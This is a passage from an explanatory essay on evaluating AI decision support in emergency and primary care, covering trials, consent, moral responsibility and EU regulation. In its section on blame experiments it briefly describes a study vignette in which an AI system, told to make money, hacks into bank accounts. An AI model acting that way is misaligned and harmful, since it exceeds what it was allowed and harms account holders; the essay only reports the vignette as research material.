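The reporting guideline sets standards for the report, not for the program being tested, so a study can satisfy every item and still have poor results. Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) followed it in *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, which tested an assistant for newborn care at two public health facilities in Kenya.

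A pilot can also show that staff don't open the program. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, introduced a tool built on a language model in 2024. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians used it in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations over three months. In the first month, use ranged from 29% at one clinic to 54% at another.

Pilots are too small to detect rare harms reliably. If a program seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a pilot with 300 patients has a 74% chance of recording no serious harm. As a rule of thumb, after n patients without a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which is one in 100 for a pilot of 300.

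### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

A controlled trial can show when a good program changes nothing. The standard for reporting these trials is CONSORT-AI, which Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues published in 2020 as an addition to the general checklist for randomised trials. Researchers who follow it report the program's version, the skills its users need, how they handled missing or poor data, how the output contributed to decisions, and an analysis of the program's errors. Without these details, readers of a negative trial can't tell whether the program was wrong, the data never reached it, or people ignored it.

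Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) ran an early trial of this kind at Copenhagen's emergency call centre, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise this from what the caller says, then talk the caller through chest compressions. A model analysed the calls and, every second, estimated the chance that the call was about a cardiac arrest. If the estimate was high enough, a computer randomly chose whether to show the dispatcher an alert.

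By itself the model did well. Across 169,049 calls it detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%, and it was usually quicker. The trial itself compared 654 confirmed arrests that the model had flagged:

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Instructions for chest compressions started | 64.8% | 61.9% |
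| Average time to recognition | about 1.7 minutes | about 1.7 minutes |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Dispatchers who saw the alert on their main screen still failed to recognise 22 arrests.

They had some reason to be sceptical, since 82% of the alerts they saw were false. Following every alert in both groups would have identified 54 more arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That may well be worth it in a city with ambulances to spare, but it depends on who else needs them.

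The result is also less negative than it looks, because Blomberg's group planned the trial to detect a rise of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers in the control group already recognised 90.5% of arrests, which left room for a rise of only 9.5. Their rate was above the usual 77.5%, presumably because arrests that the model can spot are easier for people too. The data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of nearly 7 points. The trial was not designed to measure survival. It also had practical problems of the kind that CONSORT-AI is meant to bring out. The servers were too small, and the model missed a quarter of all calls while they were down.

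### When the control group learns from the program

Every dispatcher in Copenhagen took some calls with alerts and some without. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge that dispatchers could have learned from the alerts and then done better on the calls without them. For example, a dispatcher who repeatedly sees an alert when callers describe odd, gasping breaths may start to notice that description without an alert.

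A trial that randomises patients can underestimate a program's benefit if paramedics learn from the program and apply what they learned to patients they treat without it. This is called contamination. Suppose a program raises the number of correct tags from 80 in 100 to 88, and paramedics who use it for half of their patients learn enough to get 84 right without it. The trial will find a gain of 4 when the real gain is 8. A trial can also exaggerate the benefit if paramedics come to rely on the program and do worse without it than they did before.

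Researchers can avoid most of this by randomising clinicians, wards or ambulance stations, so that each one works either with the program or without it. The cost is a larger trial, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ (rho) measures, from 0 to 1, how alike one clinician's patients are. With 94 patients per clinician and a ρ of only 0.01, the design effect is 1.93, so a trial needs almost twice as many patients.

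The Kenyan tool went through such a trial. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers, who have three years' medical training and do much of the work of doctors. The officers saw 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. An earlier comparison in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered about 40,000 visits and linked an almost identical tool to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

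The trial confirmed part of this. In a sample of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to approve the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the officer had the tool, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics, with one busy clinic supplying 23% of the patients in one group and 9% in the other. Such imbalances are a common risk when researchers randomise a hundred people instead of ten thousand.

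Officers' reliance on the tool was again a weak point. A panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The panel thought their response was justified in just 28.4% of cases.

Keeping the groups separate was also hard. A wrong setting briefly gave some officers in the control group access to the tool, and hundreds of patients saw more than one officer, or one who had not agreed to take part. Deaths and hospital stays were so rare that detecting a modest effect on them would have required more than 100,000 patients. The trial therefore does not rule out a small benefit, but it makes a large one unlikely.

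Staggered start dates are another option when every site wants the program eventually. Twelve ambulance stations might draw lots to start in January, April, July or October, three at a time. In May, researchers can compare the six stations that have started with the six that have not, and each station with its own past. A bad flu season affects both groups, so researchers are less likely to mistake it for an effect of the program. The method needs a fair number of sites. Three hospitals can start in only six different orders, so even if the program had no effect, the order that makes it look best would be drawn one time in six.

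### Emergency-department triage

The largest of the recent studies covered three hospitals. Taylor and colleagues published it in *NEJM AI* in 2025, and *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) gives further results. The study tested a tool that predicts whether a patient will need intensive care, emergency surgery or admission. The tool uses the prediction to suggest a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, with reasons in plain language. The nurse then chooses the level. The three emergency departments, all in one American health system, started using the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The analysis compared the 180 days before each start with the 180 days after, covering 170,723 visits in all.

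| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Patients given level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Median length of stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |
| Visits | 81,464 | 89,259 |

Nurses put patients they are unsure about in level 3, where patients tend to wait longest. Moving some of them to levels 4 and 5 let the departments treat them in a fast track. After adjusting for other changes, Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool.

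These departments had no control group, so attributing the shorter stays to the decision support depends on the adjustment. The two neighbouring 180-day periods also fall in different halves of the year, and at the first site the earlier one included the pandemic winter of 2020–21. A shorter stay does not help a patient who was sicker than she looked and was sent to the fast track by mistake. Levin's paper is mainly about money (revenue rose by $15.4 million), and its authors include employees of two diagnostics companies.

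A simpler remedy may work nearly as well. In a 13-week field trial at Mayo Clinic in Arizona, a simple protocol for deciding where to treat patients shortened stays by 11 minutes among more than 11,000 people (Shryock, 2026). The hospitals differ too much to compare this result fairly with the 15.6-minute reduction. Still, to learn what a program adds, a hospital should compare it with an improved written rule as well as with current practice.

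*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports much larger effects in Istanbul. It compared Infermedica, an AI-supported system, with two standard triage scales, using 6,000 patients for each. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester scale, and complications fell from 10.25% to 4.42%.

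There are good reasons to doubt that the program did this. The study's estimate for deaths (an odds ratio between 0.32 and 0.47) is so precise that it would normally require several hundred deaths in the two groups. That many would be startling, because the study left out patients with unstable vital signs. It also left out anyone who came back during the study or moved to another hospital, which nobody could have known at triage. If one system sent more people home too early, the study could have missed some of its failures. Boğa accepts that the study can't firmly establish cause, and it covered one hospital for 23 days.

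### How seldom studies measure outcomes or oversight

Most of the 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* did not measure deaths. Of the 20 studies on screening and triage, 17 reported favourable results and none reported negative ones, but a result could count as favourable just because staff read scans faster. Only about 86 studies compared people with and without the machine. Four of the 26 studies on choosing or planning treatment judged the tool by what happened to patients, although effects on patients should be easiest to see in that kind of study.

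The evidence on oversight is no stronger. Fifty-seven studies measured trust, mostly by asking people how they felt. Seventeen looked at what people did, such as how often they overrode the machine, and six checked whether trust matched the machine's reliability. Twenty-seven studies discussed accountability, but the review found that researchers rarely tested it. Only six proposed recording when and how the machine had influenced a decision, and six proposed monitoring a program for declining performance after its introduction.

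Some of this would be easy to fix. A trial that already logs the program's advice and the clinician's decision can report how often clinicians caught the program's errors.

### Consent when the patient cannot give it

Pamplin's objection that trauma patients can't consent in advance applies to any trial in which the program might change their care. In Copenhagen, the dispatchers gave written consent but the callers and patients did not, and the regional ethics committee waived the need for its approval. This arrangement is easier to accept for an alert that can only add a warning than for a program that might move a patient down the queue.

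American law has an exception for emergency research, which the Food and Drug Administration adopted in 1996. Researchers may enrol people without consent if, among other things:

- the patients' lives are in danger, and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory
- the patients can't consent, and treatment can't wait for someone who could consent for them
- the patients themselves stand to benefit
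- the research could not practicably go ahead otherwise

The researchers must also consult the communities where the trial will run, announce it publicly before it starts, publish the results, and have an independent committee monitor the data. They have to try to reach a relative in the time the treatment allows, and tell the patient or family about the trial afterwards.

A triage trial could plausibly meet the first condition, given how poorly START performs in pooled studies. The promise of benefit is harder to meet, because triage moves some patients up by moving others down. A program might save more people overall and still be worse for a particular patient with a red tag. Researchers could answer that each patient has a better chance with the program, because nobody knows beforehand who will lose. That holds only if the program doesn't systematically put one group last.

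Consent from relatives means little when a responder has ten seconds to triage a patient. It means even less if a whole ambulance station uses the program, because relatives can then keep a patient's records out of the study but can't choose a different kind of triage for him. Researchers therefore have to rely mainly on consulting the community beforehand. For a mass-casualty trial, they would have to consult the whole region the stations serve, years before anyone knows who the patients will be.

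A second American rule lets ethics boards waive consent for research that poses no more than minimal risk. It suits silent running, in which staff don't see the program's output, and perhaps tests of a tool that only rearranges the information on a nurse's screen. Few boards are likely to apply it to a program that helps decide who gets the last ambulance.

### The evaluation of AI triage in the NHS

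Britain's National Health Service (NHS) is introducing AI triage to direct people to a family doctor, a pharmacy or an emergency department. NHS England announced in July 2026, in *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, that the tool would be part of the NHS App. Stan (2026), in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*, reports that the tool will reach 200,000 patients in its first year and all app users by April 2028.

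Alongside the announcement, NHS England said that a trial at one practice in Sussex had cut the number of people queuing on the phone by 29%. According to the method quoted in Trust the Evidence's *Statistics, claims and AI*, the trial compared the practice's average monthly phone figures for December 2024 to April 2025 with those for the same months a year later. Comparing the same months removes seasonal differences, but one practice with no control group can't show what caused the change.

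The newsletter's writers complained to the statistics regulator. *The 29% AI miracle statistic*, published in Trust the Evidence, reports that the figures NHS England later released gave about 27.5%, and that AI was apparently already managing calls at the practice before the "before" period began. The regulator has asked NHS England to explain which intervention the figure is supposed to measure.

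A proper evaluation is under way at DECIDE, a research centre run by the University of Oxford and RAND Europe (and unconnected with the DECIDE-AI standard). RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* sets out its questions, including which tools the NHS already uses, how well they work and for whom, whether they widen inequalities in access to care, how practices monitor them, and how triage at the doctor's surgery should fit with triage in the app. The researchers will also advise on what kind of evaluation could inform decisions to adopt, keep or stop such a service.

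These are sensible questions for a technology already in use, but they describe a rapid evaluation rather than a trial, and none covers a patient outcome such as a late diagnosis or an avoidable emergency admission. The gradual rollout could be used to measure these outcomes. If NHS England randomly chose which areas got the tool first, the areas still waiting would serve as the control group.

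## Who is morally responsible for a shared decision

A trial can show how many patients die after a program gives bad advice, but it can't show who is morally responsible for the deaths. For example, a medic at a coach crash might have 30 seconds for each casualty. One man is pale and quiet but answers her questions, and she is about to tag him red. Her program rates him yellow, which is less urgent. She knows it did better than medics in tests, so she follows the rating and moves on. The man is bleeding internally and dies 40 minutes later, while the ambulances are taking red-tagged casualties to hospital.

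The medic chose the tag, but she did not act alone. Engineers trained the program, a company sold it, the ambulance service bought it, and a commander told crews to use it that day.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Someone who asks whether the medic was responsible may mean any of four things:

| | Question | Answer for the medic |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Did her act contribute to the death? | Yes. A red tag would probably have got him an earlier ambulance. |
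| Duty | Was it her job to prevent such deaths? | Yes, as far as she could. |
| Blame | Did she do something wrong, without an excuse? | It depends on what she knew and could do. |
| Answering for it | Does she owe anyone an explanation? | Yes, even if she deserves no blame. |

Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans*, explains the last row with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame, yet he ought to apologise to the family and tell them what happened. Giubilini takes the reason from another philosopher, Maximilian Kiener, who argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to prevent it. Drivers have a duty not to hit people. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it owes no explanation, because nobody has a duty to guard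 against hidden vases.

Besides cause and duty, blame requires control over the act and knowledge of what one was doing. Most philosophers accept these two conditions, and *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) uses them. Someone who lacked either is excused only if the lack was not their own fault. A medic who skipped the training on the program's weaknesses, for example, is not excused by not knowing about them.

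The medic had some control, since nothing stopped her from choosing red, but in 30 seconds she could not do the examination that might have revealed the bleeding. She knew that the program sometimes made mistakes, but not that it was making one now. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* argues that such uncertainty is ordinary in medicine, and that we should judge whether relying on the machine was reasonable given what the doctor knew. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the machine was right in 15 of the 25 disagreements, so siding with it was more likely to be correct. The odds would be lower if the medic had seen something the program couldn't, such as the man's grey skin.

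Lang and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a radiologist thinks a tumour is malignant but defers to a more accurate machine, and the patient dies. The radiologist had time to think and could have ordered a biopsy to be safe. The medic could also have tagged the man red as a precaution, but doing so may take a place in an ambulance from another casualty.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

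*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a fairly simple rule for assigning responsibility with ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it doesn't. This is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do. For example, someone who uses a candle properly and burns down his house is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

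Matthias argued that machines that learn create what he called a responsibility gap. They change their own behaviour during use, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what they will do, and nobody has enough control over them to deserve the blame. Society could avoid the gap by giving up such machines, but he thought that unrealistic.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places without a senior pathologist. Its makers tuned it to miss as few cancers as possible, which meant accepting more false alarms, and these can also do serious harm. Matthias argues that an expert can't check each result and take responsibility for it, since the program is there precisely because no expert is available. Similarly, an ambulance service with a surgeon to check every tag would hardly need a triage program, and a medic with 30 seconds to check a tag is a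 poor substitute for a surgeon.

His argument works best for a machine that keeps learning on the job. If the makers freeze a triage program before releasing it, they can test it on thousands of patients and publish how often it misses internal bleeding. They can't predict that it will miss this man's bleeding, just as nobody can predict which patient will get a false result from a blood test, and people don't usually see a responsibility gap there. It is more reasonable to ask whether anyone could have known that this kind of error happens and roughly how often. A gap is most plausible when the failure comes from a combination of conditions that no sensible test would have covered.

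A death can also leave a gap in one kind of responsibility but not in others. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, cites a European Commission report on driverless vehicles that distinguishes between having nobody to explain a harm, nobody to blame for it and nobody to pay compensation for it. If the ambulance service explains the man's death and compensates his family, the only gap that could remain is having nobody to blame.

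### Many hands

A decision can involve so many people that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), writing about government, called this "the problem of many hands". He rejected two common solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. He proposed judging each official by what they caused and how freely and knowingly they acted, and then examining each excuse.

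Everyone involved in the 30-second case has an excuse. The engineers had few records of patients who bled internally while still able to talk. The company told its customers to run their own tests, but the service had no money for them. The trainer had only a morning with the crews, and the medic had only half a minute. Bleher and Braun (2022) argue in *Diffused responsibility* that decision support in hospitals tends to spread responsibility in this way, so that one could assign it to any of several people.

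Thompson's method still rules out one excuse, that a person's omission made no difference. Suppose the program would have missed one such bleed in 400 with better data, proper local tests and full training, and that leaving out each of these doubled the rate, so that it missed one in 50. The people behind the three omissions can each say that the others did just as much, but each omission doubled the man's risk. Whether they deserve blame depends on their other excuses. The trainer asked for a week but got a morning, which is a much better excuse than not having thought about it.

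### The moral crumple zone

In practice the public may examine only the medic's excuses. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. As the nearest person, the operator protects the system by taking the blame for it, even though they barely controlled it.

Her main historical case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so operators relied on another reading, which was misleading. Thinking there was too much water, they turned off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. The repair of a clogged pipe had set off the accident, and managers had known about the clog for weeks without shutting down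 the reactor to fix it. Newspapers blamed human error. The president's commission criticised the whole system, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not failed.

Elish argues that the operators' share of the blame was far larger than their share of control, though she doesn't claim that they did nothing wrong. The medic is in a similar position. The program's log will record that she accepted a yellow tag for a dying man, but probably not that she had a morning's training and that changing a tag took four taps. A rule that "a human makes the final decision" can make this worse, because it assigns her the blame without giving her the time or information to decide well.

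### Whom people blame in experiments

Experiments so far suggest that people don't always blame the nearest human. In one study in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame rating of 78.4 and the user 45. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) found that people blamed machines and humans about equally for the same bail decisions, but expected humans to take more responsibility for what happened next. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites Noh's evidence that laypeople spread responsibility across the people and machines involved.

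Clinicians' views are more relevant to the medic. In *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), clinicians divided liability for a patient's bad reaction to a drug that an AI agent had prescribed. They could assign it to the developer, the regulator, the health system, the patient's clinician or the patient. In some versions, the agent acted without consulting anyone. In another, it reported low confidence and referred the prescription to the patient's clinician, who agreed and wrote down why. This shifted part of the responsibility to the patient's clinician.

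Blame seems to follow whoever appears to have made the choice, as with the AI that chose to hack the accounts and the clinician who approved the doubtful prescription. If that is right, the medic is at risk of blame because accepting the yellow tag looks like a choice. A "low confidence" label would help her if she had time to examine the man again, but otherwise it might mainly shift the blame from the company to her.

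None of these studies involved triage or a 30-second limit, and they show how people assign blame, not whether they assign it fairly. To test whether the time limit affects blame, researchers could tell some participants that the medic had 30 seconds and others that she had ten minutes. They could then ask the questions that mock jurors answered about each party in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026): whether it contributed to the harm, whether it did so intentionally, whether it should have prevented the harm, and whether it could have done so with reasonable effort. If both groups blamed the medic equally, the result would support Elish's concern.

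### Meaningful human control

One way to avoid both gaps and scapegoats is to design systems so that people keep real control over them. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments supported the principle without knowing exactly what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define it. For them, having a person in the loop is not enough, because someone who just presses a button whenever a light comes on has no meaningful control. They set two necessary conditions:

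- **Tracking.** The system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system is able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Tracking concerns what the system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. A triage program could learn that people who can talk are seldom dying. It would be right about most of them, but it would have rated this man yellow whether or not he was bleeding, so it would fail the tracking condition. A program that detects most such bleeding but missed his could still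 pass, because the condition requires only reasonable reliability.

Tracing can place responsibility at an earlier time. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but he is responsible for the harm he causes because he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think that pilots and other operators should check beforehand that a system will let them do their duty, and that its designers must make such checks possible. For triage, this shifts attention from the medic's 30 seconds to the months before the crash, when somebody could have tested the program on patients who could talk but had internal bleeding, and told the crews the results.

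The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose the engineers know that the program misses this kind of bleeding but assume that medics will catch it, while the medics accept responsibility for the tags but overestimate the program's reliability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same pattern among programmers and military commanders, and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap even though nobody means any harm. Telling the medics what the engineers know might close the gap, but giving them the final say doesn't.

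### Tracking reasons that conflict

Suppose the medic wants to treat the worst injured first, while the ambulance service wants to save as many people as possible. A program that follows the service's policy tracks the service's reasons but not hers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition of meaningful human control requires a system to track human reasons but does not specify whose. They accept that a system can meet this definition and still serve a bad purpose.

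They suggest that a driverless car should follow the public rules of the road, not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. By analogy, a triage program should follow the service's published policy. This counts against matching programs to individual medics, as DARPA's In the Moment programme does, at least for priorities that the policy covers.

However, the policy may not settle the case. As with the ambulance plans, a program that gives survival a weight of 0.6 may send different people to hospital first than one that gives it 0.8, although both respond to the same reasons. Tracking can rule out a program that ignores a relevant reason, but it doesn't determine how much each reason should count. Tracing is more useful here, because it requires that somebody understood how a weight of 0.6 would affect patients and expected to answer for it.

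### The case against any gap

Some philosophers think no responsibility gap exists, because the people who build, buy and deploy these programs know that they make mistakes. In a version of this argument by Ezio Di Nucci, which Danaher discusses, hospital managers let a machine decide how to divide money between treatments. They would be responsible for a bad decision if they had made it themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why handing it to a machine should excuse them. By the same reasoning, a commander who orders crews to follow the program's ratings is as responsible for the yellow tag as if he had ordered the tag himself.

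Daniel Tigard, whom Danaher and Giubilini discuss, argues that the idea of a responsibility gap is confused. If people can trace the harm to a human, that human is responsible. If they can't, nobody is a proper target for blame, so it makes no sense to demand one. He also doesn't think machines are uniquely hard to understand. Doctors often can't fully explain their judgments, which hidden biases may affect, but they are still responsible for them. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon similarly argue that the debate corresponds to old disagreements about responsibility, including how much weight to give reactions such as resentment.

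Lang and colleagues reply that following the accepted standard of care doesn't prove that the standard is good enough. They add that a harm can usually be traced to many people, and that causing a harm is not the same as being morally responsible for it.

The no-gap argument is convincing when people knew what kind of risk they were taking. Suppose the service had good evidence that the program missed one internal bleed in 50 and that medics on their own missed two in 50. Suppose it then chose the program, knowing that some patients would still die from errors, but fewer than before. The service owes the man's family an explanation of that choice, but nobody deserves blame for it. A death can be nobody's fault without leaving a responsibility gap, as when a patient dies despite careful surgery.

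The argument is weaker if the service knew only that the program was right 85% of the time. The service couldn't tell from that figure whether the errors were mostly harmless or mostly missed bleeds, so it can't have knowingly accepted the risk that killed this man. It may still be at fault for not asking what kinds of errors the program made.

### Taking responsibility without fault

Lang and colleagues think responsibility gaps are real, and that people should fill them by voluntarily taking responsibility for harms they are not to blame for. Clinicians and hospitals would explain the machine's part in the decision and make amends, while programmers and their companies would try to anticipate errors and prevent them from happening again. In the 30-second case, the medic would tell the family that she had relied on a program that is rarely wrong, and that she was sorry. The ambulance service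 would help with the family's losses, and the company would study the missed bleed and try to improve the program.

Lang and colleagues argue that blameless people should do this because everyone involved chose to use a machine whose reasoning they could not inspect, knowing that it would sometimes be wrong. They also borrow the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation", which describes cases where doing the right thing deserves special praise, and failing to do it deserves no blame but is still wrong.

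That is a weak basis for getting a company to cooperate. If the company can refuse without blame, it may well do so. The medic has to face the family, so she will find refusing much harder, and she could end up in the moral crumple zone because she took on responsibility voluntarily. Lang and colleagues want to share the burden partly to prevent this, but Kiener's account of answering for a harm gives a firmer reason for sharing it. The company and the service both contributed to the death and both had a duty to guard against it, so they owe the family an explanation whether or not they offer one.

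### Danaher on tragic choices

John Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Suppose the program had detected the man's bleeding but given him a low rating because saving him would have occupied the only free crew for an hour, during which two other people would probably have died. His death would then not be the result of a mistake, and whoever the crew treated, someone else who deserved help would go without it.

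Danaher calls a choice tragic when moral duties conflict and the duty that loses does not disappear, and treats medical triage as perhaps the clearest kind. A mistaken belief about the date of a wedding goes away once someone learns the right date, but a medic who saves two people still has the sense of having failed the third. Some philosophers would say that the medic has no duty to do the impossible, or that saving two lives outweighs saving one. Danaher replies that the conflict is a heavy burden even if it only seems real to the person who has to choose.

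He describes three ways of coping. People can tell themselves there was no real conflict, make the choice and live with it, or delegate it. Delegating to another person often just moves the distress, as when social media companies pay moderators to look at horrific material so that others don't have to. A machine feels no distress, but people get the full benefit of delegating to it only if they don't then blame a human for the machine's choice, which means accepting a responsibility gap.

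Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to reliable systems that take the conflicting values into account, so it does not cover the original 30-second case, in which the program missed the bleeding. The argument also doesn't fit decision support very well, because as long as the medic has the final say, she still has to choose between the man and the two others and keeps the burden that delegation was supposed to remove.

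Full delegation would relieve her, but there may be simpler ways to do that. Danaher considers the objection that a lottery would also spare people the choice. He agrees that lotteries are sometimes right, but says that many decisions need a machine that weighs the reasons, because the reasons are not evenly balanced or there are too many factors for a person to handle. In triage, drawing lots is enough if two casualties are truly tied. If they are not, the machine needs weights, and somebody has to choose or at least approve them before the crash, which leads back to human responsibility.

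Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision remain responsible for it. Danaher answers that delegating can be blameless even when the result is terrible. For example, two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field are not responsible for where the arbitrator draws the line. But both farmers agreed to the arbitrator, who can explain the decision, whereas the man at the crash never agreed to the program. The service chose it, and the risk was to his life.

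Critics also fear what Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering, in which an organisation hides its part in a harm by blaming a machine. An ambulance service that had cut its crews to save money could describe every death as a tragic choice by the program. Danaher acknowledges this danger. He wants people to discuss openly, before they delegate a choice, whether it is really tragic, and he suggests insurance funds to compensate anyone who suffers serious unexpected harm. These precautions are sensible, but the discussion would also narrow the responsibility gap considerably, because the people who took part could answer for its outcome. There is still good reason not to blame the medic, or perhaps anyone, for a death that followed from a defensible policy.

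The last objection is that machines can make tragic choices harder to ignore, since programmers have to state the trade-offs exactly. Danaher responds that designers can also hide how a system weighs the values, and that this is sometimes better. For triage, this is the least persuasive part of his argument. Hiding the weighting conflicts with Daniels and Sabin's requirement that the reasons for rationing be public, and it would make errors very hard to find. The man's family could not learn whether he died because the program missed his bleeding, a fault its makers would have to correct, or because it put two other people first, a policy the service would have to defend.

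## What the law asks of clinicians, hospitals and makers

If the man at the coach crash dies after the medic accepts the program's yellow tag, his family may have claims against the medic, the ambulance service that employs her, and the company that made the program. Liability law determines who has to compensate the family. Regulation sets duties in advance, and a public authority enforces them. A company that breaks a regulation doesn't automatically owe anyone compensation, but the breach often makes a claim easier to win.

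### Emergency triage under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Point 5(d) of Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, covers systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities in dispatching emergency services, "as well as of emergency healthcare patient triage systems" (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The grammar of that last phrase is odd, but the European Commission reads it as covering triage tools. The Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of official examples, includes a tool that prioritises patients in an emergency department and an assistant that listens to emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition, much like the one in the Copenhagen trial.

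That emergency-department example covers only tools that make no clinical assessment or diagnosis. A program that judges from vital signs how badly someone is hurt is probably a medical device. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such a product is high-risk if device law requires an independent body to check it. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, quotes a passage applying this to emergency triage. EU device law puts software in its top risk class if the decisions it informs could cause death, so a tagging program would need that independent check. The program is therefore high-risk by one route or the other, unless its makers intend it only for military use, which the Act exempts.

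The law firm Osborne Clarke points out that one listed module can make a whole system high-risk under the draft guidelines. A map that showed casualties as plain pins might not be high-risk, but adding an evacuation ranking would make it so.

Article 14 governs how makers design high-risk systems. The person overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it is behaving oddly
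- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

These measures must suit the risks and the setting, so a program that needs four taps to change a tag might well not comply. But Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision, so a medic can have all these powers and still have only 30 seconds to use them.

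The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the "deployer", which here is the hospital or ambulance service. The service must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, stop using it if it appears to present a risk, and report serious incidents. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a system listed in Annex III helps make decisions about them. The text has no exception for unconscious casualties, so a service would presumably have to tell them later.

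A service that gave its crews one morning's training could struggle to show it met the second of these duties. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It recommends recording who reviews the output, what they may decide and when they should intervene.

Most of this does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties days before the first of them were due:

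| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The amended Act has no separate date for a triage tool that falls under both of the first two rows, so a cautious service would plan for the earlier of the two dates. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it is exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old program indefinitely, while a public one has until 2030 to comply.

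Until then, triage programs that count as medical devices must still comply with medical device law. Makers and deployers must also support their staff's "AI literacy", a duty that the Omnibus softened. Data protection law already restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning may apply when a medic accepts every suggested tag, although a court might hesitate to extend a ruling about lending to roadside triage.

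### The EU's new product liability rules

The AI Act gives injured patients no right to compensation. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so negligence claims still depend on each country's own law. Claims about defective products follow common European Union rules. The new rules, in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Rules from 1985 continue to cover older products, so for some years a case may depend on when the program was first sold.

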